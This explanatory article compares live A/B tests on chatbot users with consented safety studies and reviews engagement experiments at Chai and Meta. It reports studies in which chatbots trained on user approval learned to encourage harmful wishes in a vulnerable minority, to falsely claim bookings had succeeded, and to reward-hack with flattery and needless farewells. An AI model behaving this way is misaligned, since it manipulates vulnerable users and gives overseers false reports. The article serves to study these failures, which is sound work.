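# Product tests on live users and consented safety studies: unequal data on how people respond to AI

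## Two ways of learning how people respond to AI

Companies that run AI chatbots use A/B tests to decide which changes to release to everyone. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns live users to different versions of the product and compares what they do. These users came to the chatbot for their own purposes and agreed only to the product's terms of service. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot manipulates people or makes them lonelier usually run consented studies, in which people learn about the research beforehand and agree to take part.

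Some campaigners and researchers argue that this arrangement leaves those who study harm with far less data than those who build the products. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly active users, more than 100 million of them paying subscribers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the total passed one billion in August 2026 and stood at 1.2 billion by late September. These are OpenAI's own counts. The company can draw test subjects from this pool, which is much larger than any single test needs.

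### One change, tested by both routes

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound warmer. The new version acknowledges how a person seems to feel before answering, and praises them more.

To run an A/B test, engineers first build the warmer version, perhaps by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. Then they decide how many users to include, say one per cent who will get the warmer chatbot and another one per cent who will keep the old one for comparison. Each group is called an arm. Software randomly assigns each account to an arm and keeps it there, so that a person who returns tomorrow meets the same chatbot. For ChatGPT, one per cent of weekly users would be 12 million people in each arm.

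The team also chooses what to compare. Two common choices are engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the product (messages sent, days active), and retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, such as four weeks. The company's servers log this activity anyway, so nobody has to fill in a form. At the end the analysts do a subtraction:

effect of the warmer tone = average outcome in the warm arm − average outcome in the old arm

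Because users were assigned to the two versions at random, the groups should be similar in age, mood, reasons for using the chatbot and everything else, apart from random variation. Any difference in results too large for random variation to explain must therefore come from the tone. If retention has risen and no other measure has got worse, the company will probably release the warmer version. Most people in the test never learn about it. Meta has run live tests of this general kind on its social chatbots.

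University psychologists studying the same change might want to know whether a warmer chatbot makes people lonelier. They first write a protocol and send it to an ethics review board (in the US, an institutional review board), which must approve research on people before it starts. The board might ask who will read the conversations, or what the team will do if a participant writes about suicide. Once the board approves, the team advertises for volunteers and usually pays them.

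Each volunteer then gives informed consent after learning what the study involves, its risks, what the researchers will record, and that they may leave at any time. The researchers can still withhold which version a participant will get, just as drug trials don't tell patients whether they will receive the placebo. The researchers randomly assign each participant to the warm arm or the old arm. Participants use their assigned chatbot for some weeks and answer a loneliness questionnaire at the start and the end. The researchers then do the same subtraction as before, using loneliness scores instead of retention.

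Both are randomised experiments, then, and both can show cause and effect. The consented version has no built-in weakness on that score.

In a consented study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with the one-day group as the comparison. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10, with p = 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in a hundred if abstaining had no effect). The gap was still there two weeks after everyone had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. These results are notable because most participants were not looking for company from AI; 84.4% said that productivity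 was their most frequent use. The evidence is limited because participants knew they had given up AI, which can affect how they answer a questionnaire. But the company's own logs could not have produced the finding, because they would show only two weeks without messages.

Outsiders have less evidence when a company changes a chatbot's tone for everyone at once. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering, roughly the reverse of the imagined change. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the response through Reddit. They collected 54,861 posts from forums about ChatGPT and about Replika, a companion app that had changed abruptly in 2023, and compared the thirty days before each update with the thirty days after. On the ChatGPT forum, the share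 of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 percent. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users. The design also has no randomly chosen group that kept the old model, so the result also includes the effects of anything else that happened that month, such as the publicity around the launch. A company can create such a group by leaving some accounts on the old version.

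### The claim in four parts

In August 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, wrote that psychiatrists, engineers and psychologists all name a lack of good data as an obstacle to studying AI's effects on people. They want conversation logs, the records of what users and the chatbot wrote, preferably following the same anonymised person over weeks and months. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, reached a similar view from his experience of social media. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that outsiders can study a social media feed by collecting what it shows to public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chat.

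Product tests on live users and consented safety studies differ in how many people they observe, which outcomes they record, what permission they need, and who controls and publishes the results. These differences are worth considering separately because a company or a government could change any one of them without changing the others.

Safety researchers can study far fewer people than AI companies can. Zhao and colleagues had one participant for roughly every 1.9 million people who use ChatGPT in a week. Researchers can ask users to donate their old transcripts, but the Center for Humane Technology describes this as slow, costly and limited to small groups. It also cites WildChat, a free public collection of donated chats. Many of those chats were with obsolete models, and people who are happy to publish their chats may differ from those who are not.

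The outcomes differ in kind as well as in quantity. Retention is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the company wants to know, which is whether the warmer chatbot serves people better. People do tend to come back to a tool that helps them, but they also come back to flattery and to habits they would rather be rid of. If the warm arm's retention went up by two points, the company could not tell from that number alone whether it had produced help, flattery or an unwanted habit. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), before chatbots were in wide use, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described the same mismatch in a news feed trained on clicks and likes instead of people's considered preferences. A loneliness questionnaire is also a proxy, but it is much closer to what the researchers want to know, so the smaller study may have the advantage on outcomes.

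The company relies on terms of service that users accepted when they signed up, while the psychologists need a review board's approval and each participant's consent. Review takes time, and requiring consent leaves out anyone who would refuse. A careful board may also insist on excluding people in crisis, who could be the ones most affected by a change in tone. Companies can ask for consent too. OpenAI took part in a four-week ChatGPT trial whose participants had all consented.

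Of the differences between the two methods, control most affects what the public learns. A company that runs an A/B test chooses the question and can keep the answer to itself. Belli finds much the same pattern in safety testing under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, where the company chooses the method, defines what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes its own framework, and no third party has to confirm any of it. Some academics get access through partnerships, but the Center for Humane Technology calls these one-off and time-limited, and adds that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill might hesitate to publish unflattering results.

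The Center is not neutral. It was launching its own programme for measuring AI's effects, and it had advised the legal team of a family whose sixteen-year-old son died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT. Still, the main factual claim in its complaint, that the companies hold the fullest records, does not depend on its motives.

A stronger claim, that the companies already know what their products do to people and are keeping quiet, is more doubtful. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said close to the opposite in October 2026 at a conference on the psychological effects of AI: "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage their products can cause." The quotation comes from a personal site, SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), and is a campaigner's opinion. It is at least plausible, because a company that records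 only engagement could run a thousand A/B tests on tone without finding out whether anyone became lonelier.

A commenter on the Center for Humane Technology's post similarly objected that much of what matters happens after and around a conversation, and that neither companies nor people who donate their chats can supply that information. Researchers can learn some of it only by asking people. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. According to SmarterArticles, between two and four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A transcript might hint at this preference, but it would not show how common it is among children in general, including those who do not use chatbots.

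### Why automated research sharpens the question

AI systems do a growing share of research work, and they are well suited to some kinds of safety testing because no person has to take part. Transluce, a research organisation, tested dozens of chatbots in more than 50,000 simulated dialogues with imagined people in psychological crisis, according to РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ*, a Ukrainian report of an Axios story. The researchers found that chatbots had become less likely to reinforce delusions, but that most would still carry out indirect requests connected with suicide or delusion. Such tests can run in bulk, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat them when a new model comes out. However, no number of simulated dialogues can show how a real person would feel or act after reading what a chatbot writes.

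In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell made the general case for studying people. They argued that training AI to do what humans want requires knowing how humans reason, judge and err, which researchers can learn only through experiments. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. Debate should work if judges tend to favour the true answer, but it could make matters worse if they reward whatever suits their biases. Irving and Askell suggested starting with all-human experiments, with some people playing the part of the AI, so that the work need not wait for better machines. They conceded that people are slow and expensive compared with computers.

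Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) considers the prospect of AI systems doing safety research themselves, and sorts research by how easily people can check the results. What he calls "number-go-up" work is the easiest to check, because it is judged only by whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Ordinary experimental science is harder to check, and conceptual work, which people can assess only by thinking about it, is harder still. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating experimental research. He worries that progress in AI capabilities could speed up while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour.

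Carlsmith's categories fit product tests well, though he was not writing about them. An A/B test on retention is number-go-up work, because retention is easy to measure and the users are already there. An AI system could propose a hundred variations in tone, test each on some live users and keep the winners. A study of loneliness is ordinary science that moves at human speed. AI systems could draft its protocol and analyse its data overnight, but researchers would still have to find volunteers and wait while they spent two weeks without a chatbot. If research becomes quick and easy except where it needs consenting people, companies will get better at raising engagement faster than anyone gets better at learning what that engagement does to users.

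In a reply to Carlsmith's essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter takes a similar asymmetry further. The commenter argues that progress in capabilities can ultimately be checked against something objective, such as revenue, while alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) can be checked only by human judgement, which may be faulty. On this view, alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, however much effort goes into it. The argument applies only partly to a harm such as loneliness, which psychologists can measure, though imperfectly, with a questionnaire. It applies more strongly to manipulation, because people must first agree on what counts as manipulation.

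One answer is to automate the participants too, with one AI system playing the user and another playing the chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology objects that this assumes AI systems can imitate people accurately, and that testing the assumption would take a large body of real conversations, which outside researchers lack. Transluce's own project partly supports this objection, since OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised templates of users' messages to make the simulations realistic. Bulk testing may also look more conclusive than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even when they are not trying to sabotage the work, because so much of it consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One such task is judging whether simulated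 teenagers respond to a warmer chatbot as real teenagers would, and checking that judgement requires studying real teenagers.

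## What a larger sample can and cannot show

The number of people a study needs depends mainly on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. A change that made most people much lonelier would show up in a group of a hundred, but one that pushed one person in ten thousand into a crisis could go unnoticed among fifty thousand. Before starting a study, researchers decide how many participants they need by using statistical power, which is the chance that the study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

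### How many people a test needs

For a comparison of two equally large arms, a common rule of thumb is:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, and δ (delta) is the smallest difference between the arms that the researchers want to detect. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how widely individual outcomes spread around their average. Because the rule squares δ, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

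The rule assumes the conventional 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when none exists (a two-sided test). It also assumes the conventional 80% power, so a study would miss a real effect of size δ one time in five. The number 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. A result counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, the extra 0.84 raises the power to 80%, and the doubling allows for random variation in both arms.

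Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues credit the rule to Lehr (1992) and van Belle (2008) in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026). Product testers routinely consider power. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, experimenters from Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, wrote a well-known handbook on product testing, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). Companies need large samples because most changes to a product have very little effect. For example, thousands of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing rarely produced an effect above 0.3%.

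Rare harms need large samples too. For an outcome that either happens to a person or does not, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of people to whom it happens. OpenAI has estimated from conversation logs that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Suppose that a warmer tone raised this share by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, so that δ is 0.00015. Then:

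n ≈ 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million people per arm

At a rate of 0.07%, the company's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, detecting the same relative change would take about 2.3 million people per arm. A test with one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 12 million people, in each arm would be large enough to detect either change if the company's software could reliably identify such conversations.

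The four-week ChatGPT trial had 981 consenting participants in total. At a rate of 0.15%, researchers would expect one or two of them to show signs of suicidal planning in any one week, which is too few for any analysis to detect a 10% change. Detecting even a doubling of the rate would take more than 10,000 people per arm.

A questionnaire makes much better use of a small group, because every participant supplies a score. Solving the rule for δ gives δ ≈ 4σ/√n. With 981 people divided equally among three arms, each arm has 327, and a comparison of two arms can detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or 2.2 points on a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so a trial of this size is reasonably well suited to detecting ordinary changes in how people feel. With 12 million people per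 arm, a company could detect a shift of about 0.001 standard deviations, far too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

Statistically significant results from very small samples also tend to be overestimates, because only a very large difference can reach significance. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that giving elements of a web page rounded corners raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. By the rule above, detecting even a 10% rise would have taken more than 20,000 users per arm. When Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, with roughly two to three million users each, they measured rises of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

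They may also be entirely false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, examine a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old version of a page and 12 of 75 to the new one, an apparent rise of 337%. They calculate the chance that a significant improvement is a false alarm as follows:

false positive risk = 0.025π / [0.025π + power × (1 − π)]

In this formula, π is the share of tested ideas that have no real benefit, and 0.025 is the half of the 5% false-positive rate that falls on the side of improvement. With a power of about 3% and a generous assumption that a third of ideas work, the risk that a significant improvement is false is 63%. With 80% power, it would be about 6%. A consented trial that reported a significant rise in a harm affecting only a handful of participants would deserve similar suspicion, even if the researchers had run it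 carefully.

### Random error and bias

A larger sample reduces random error, the part of the error that would change if researchers drew the sample again. For an average, random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Bias is error in a consistent direction, caused by how people come to be in the sample or how researchers measure the outcome. Adding more people selected and measured in the same way does not reduce bias.

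In their work on rounded corners, Biswas and colleagues also compared two versions of an online advertisement that people saw almost 150,000 times. Google's advertising system shows each advertisement to the people most likely to click on it, so the two audiences could differ from the start, a problem that ten times as many views would not have fixed. The design called for an even split, but the actual split was 44 to 56. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues put the probability of so large an imbalance arising by chance at about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰.

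Voluntary feedback has a similar problem. Chatbot users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or answer an on-screen survey, but most ignore both. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside a product, and the rate varied between groups of users. If satisfied users are more likely to respond, the average response will be too favourable.

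Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error, meaning the average among those who respond minus the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

Here f is the share of the population who give feedback, and ρ (rho) is the correlation, across everyone, between giving feedback and the outcome. If satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to respond, ρ is zero. Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. This effective sample size is approximately:

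effective n ≈ [f/(1 − f)]/ρ²

The effective sample size is about 400 when f = 1% and ρ = 0.005. The formula does not include the number of users. If one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users rated it, the company would have 12 million ratings, but with this ρ they would estimate average satisfaction about as accurately as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.005 between being satisfied and leaving a rating can bias the result substantially. Suppose that half of all users are satisfied, and that 1.05% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 0.95% of dissatisfied ones. That difference corresponds to a ρ of about 0.005. The ratings will put satisfaction at 52.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high, yet with 12 million ratings the usual margin of error will be only about 0.03 points.

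Meng took the value of 0.005 from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which people's willingness to say that they would vote for Donald Trump was very slightly related to whether they took part. The same problem recurred in the pandemic. Meng's slides *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy* cite work by Bradley and colleagues, who found in 2021 that very large but unrepresentative surveys had significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the US. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample of 99% of the population must give nearly the right answer, but that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a smaller share. In Meng's example, with a ρ of 0.05, an estimate based on responses from half the population is no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400.

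For chatbot ratings, ρ could be smaller or larger than it was for voters. Researchers cannot calculate it from the ratings alone, because these contain no information about users who didn't respond. Election researchers can calculate ρ once the votes are counted, and Meng suggests using such cases to judge similar surveys. Loneliness has no equivalent count, but a company could follow up much more persistently with a small random sample of users and compare their answers with its ordinary ratings.

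This problem largely doesn't affect retention, because the company has that data for every account in the test. A/B tests also reduce the problem for ratings, because the company compares two arms instead of estimating a single average. If people in both arms are equally likely to respond, and responding is related to satisfaction in the same way in each, both averages are off by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the error. The result still describes only people who respond, and they may react to warmth differently from everyone else.

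The errors no longer cancel if the change alters who gives feedback. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) demonstrated this at Google with simulated tests of 10,000 people each. Satisfaction was identical in the two arms, but 15% of people answered the survey in the new arm and 9% in the old one, and those who answered were not typical. A plain comparison put satisfaction seven percentage points higher in the new arm. One statistical correction removed almost all of this bias when the analysts knew exactly which characteristics affected both satisfaction and responding, but left about three points of it when they had only distorted versions of those characteristics. A warmer chatbot could easily change who responds, for instance if people press thumbs-up to return a compliment.

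### When engagement rises and welfare falls

Even complete, unbiased records of what people do don't show whether they are glad they did it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest hoped someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

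Their model applies to a platform that offers a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and it divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and simply takes the next item if it appeals. System 2 thinks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as what the person really wants. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
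- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the authors call its moreishness.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the person gains v − W from each item. Once system 2 has had enough, the person would like to leave but stays for as long as items keep appealing to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. For people who visit at all, the averages are therefore:

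items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the first and lowers the second. People can foresee this, so they stop visiting if their expected welfare is negative. The table shows the effect of increasing moreishness, with illustrative values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---:|---:|
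| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, engagement is highest exactly where the user's welfare falls to zero. Past that point the user quits entirely, which often surprises a company that has watched engagement climb steadily.

A company could also lengthen visits from 10 items to 15 by making its content interesting for longer. In the same example, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, with no moreishness, gives 15 items and a welfare of 7.5. An A/B test would show the same average rise in engagement for either change. Testing more users would measure the rise more precisely but would not show which change caused it.

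The paper assumes throughout that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. It also does not conclude that engagement is always a bad sign. In one example, the more an item makes users want to keep going, the more valuable it is, and engagement and welfare rise together, but only up to a point. The paper suggests that companies could find that point by adding even small amounts of other data to their behavioural records.

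The model has limits as an account of chatbots. It treats items as independent of one another, but a conversation builds on what came before, and a person may come to depend on a chatbot over months. It also assumes the reflective self is right, though some people would defend an evening of idle chat as time well spent. Still, the model fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who had all been using AI by choice became somewhat less lonely after giving it up.

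### Harm to a minority

Suppose half of the users in each arm come back after four weeks, so the warmer tone has no average effect on retention. The tone may have affected nobody, or it may have driven away everyone who would have returned to the old version and brought back everyone who would have left. The test cannot distinguish between these cases because each person experiences only one version.

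*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that analysts generally cannot calculate the share of people a change makes worse off, even from unlimited data, and can only put limits on it. In this example the limits are 0% and 50%, with "worse off" meaning a worse outcome on whatever the test measures. Knowing more about each person narrows the range. Suppose half the users are occasional visitors, 20% of whom return in either arm, and half are regulars, 90% of whom return in either arm. The share made worse off could be as high as 45% if analysts don't know which group each user is in, but no higher than 15% if they do. Companies usually know far more about their users than a laboratory knows about its participants, which helps them narrow the range.

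Large samples also help when a harm is concentrated in a known group. If a warmer tone makes 2% of people lonelier by half a standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else, the average shifts by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take 160,000 people per arm. If researchers could identify the 2% in advance, they would need 64 of them per arm, which would mean screening about 3,200 people for each arm. A trial with 327 people per arm would include only six or seven people from this group.

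Even in a large sample, someone has to look for the group that responds differently. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes how LinkedIn checks whether its A/B tests affect some groups differently from others. For one set of measures, analysts must name the groups beforehand, such as men and women. A second method searches for groups that responded unusually, but only along characteristics the analysts supply, so a company that has never recorded which users are lonely cannot split its results by loneliness.

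Rules for stopping a harmful experiment early can fail in the same way if they are based only on the average effect. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) simulates a trial in which the treatment harms a minority by one standard deviation and has no effect on the majority. A conventional check at the halfway point could have less than a 20% chance of stopping the trial.

Training a chatbot on user feedback may create this kind of harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then repeatedly trained the chatbot to produce more of the kinds of responses users approved of and fewer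 of the kinds they didn't.

In one set of therapy-like conversations, most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful wishes, such as a wish to use drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by hints in their background information, and it still treated them differently when that information did not describe them as gullible. This behavior earned the highest average rating, so a company watching the average would have seen only an improvement.

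With 2% of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so these standard tests did not reveal the change. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they could improve the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had side effects. In a booking task, training without the filter had taught the chatbot to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

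The experiment shows what such training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it cannot show how many real users reward them, because the researchers designed the gameable users to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues explain that repeated trials with real people would have been very costly and might have raised ethical problems. The models are also old now, although the team found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which were up to about three times as large.

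Later work with live users supports part of the concern. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Han and colleagues used positive reactions from live users to train a reward model, which predicts the responses people prefer. The resulting chatbot did better in live use, but training also pushed it towards reward hacking, or raising the predicted score without giving better answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem at Meta. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so models of that feedback came to favour flattery. Meta's engineers judged these models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses. Flattery is much milder than picking out vulnerable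 people, but both arise from treating approval as proof of benefit.

Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation with real participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Some of the decisions had real stakes. These experiments provide the human reactions that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, but they did not repeatedly train a chatbot on the participants' approval.

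Williams and colleagues gave each simulated user a fixed character, gameable or not, but real people may be less consistent. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week, and that susceptibility depends on the situation. If so, a company could not protect vulnerable users just by listing them, because someone who ignores a chatbot's flattery on most days might act on it after a bereavement or a sleepless night.

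## Experiments on live users that aim at engagement

Most A/B tests on chatbots never become public. But Chai Research and Meta have published some of their live experiments in which they tried to make a chatbot more engaging or better liked, in enough detail to show what they measured and found. The experiments also show how much of a company's advantage comes from the number of its users, and how much still depends on people it pays.

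### Chai's free labels

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made the replies more engaging without paying anyone to rate them. The method is still relevant, though the chatbot, built on a small open model called GPT-J, is long obsolete.

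The team started with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, and a record of what the user did next. They labeled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back. They also labeled whether the user had pressed the button to request a different reply. The team trained a reward model to predict these labels. In live use, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted score.

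Chai tested each new reward model on live users for about twelve hours, comparing average conversation length with and without it. When a reward model beat the previous best, the company ran a longer test, splitting new users into groups of at least 10,000 and counting how many were still coming back after thirty days. The preprint's abstract reports that conversations grew by up to 70%, but the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. Thirty-day retention rose by as much as 30.3% (±4.5 points). The preprint still has "X%" in several places where a number belongs, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

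One thirty-day test compared reward models that favoured different kinds of reply:

| Replies the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those the user answers | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Those the user does not ask to replace | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Those that meet both conditions | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, although product teams often treat conversation length and retention as signs of the same thing.

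The experiments also gave a rough estimate of how much user data helps. Training the reward model on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. Irvine and colleagues saw no levelling off at 24 million replies. Their tests were sensitive enough to detect a 3% drop in conversation length from one extra second of delay.

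The measurements, however, left out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because a few enormous conversations in a sample can change the average greatly, the team averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a reasonable way to get a stable number, but on that day it would have excluded more than 6,000 conversations of over 500 messages each, which a psychologist interested in dependence would probably have examined first.

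Chai's researchers later used the same platform to compare whole chatbots. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a "blended" chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over a month of live use, it beat GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, on both retention and engagement. The paper's text reports at least 10,000 users per group, but a caption reports 5,000. Lu and colleagues concede that retention may not match what really matters, but they compensate only by also measuring how much time visitors spend. They conclude that users find such chatbots more entertaining and useful, though the experiment did not measure usefulness.

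### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Chai's reward model only chose among replies that an unchanged chatbot had written, but Meta trained the chatbot itself on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

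The team chose hearts partly because of their link with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that got a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, even after adjusting for how much people used the assistant on the first day. People who like a product may both leave hearts and come back, so the company may not be able to tell from the hearts which replies helped them.

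The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received hearts, to predict which replies would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live use. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to reject bad versions before testing them on users.

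For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
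|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The headline gain of 28% amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain because its p-value of 0.034 was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Meta assigned users, not prompts, to each version, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. By the rule of thumb for sample size, detecting a 10% change in an event this rare takes about 1.6 million prompts per arm, even if all of them are independent.

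Manual review found that the chatbot was more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This is close to the imagined test of a warmer chatbot, but run on a real product, and a product team would hope for this result.

Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with retention, but training on them led the aggressive version of the chatbot to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. This was the reward hacking mentioned earlier. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to earn one. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell after every message. In a high-scoring reply to a simple greeting, the chatbot said it had been nice chatting and wished the person a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions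 as the baseline.

The trained versions also got worse in other ways. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it gave low scores to some proper refusals because people rarely send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the team kept them and relied on the separate safety score to keep the chatbot safe. That score still fell somewhat in both versions. The paper's claim to have raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety is generous, since the version with the 28% gain lost 16% on helpfulness.

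### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* gives the fullest public account of how a company improves a chatbot by repeatedly testing it on live users. Meta's product lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its engineers, whose stated goal was to increase engagement, started on the underlying model in January 2024. By the spring of 2025 they had built fifteen versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

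For each version, the company logs conversations, removes those that fail privacy and safety filters, and samples the rest for variety. No character may account for more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. Annotators read these conversations or chat with the characters, and pick the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite replies that fall short.

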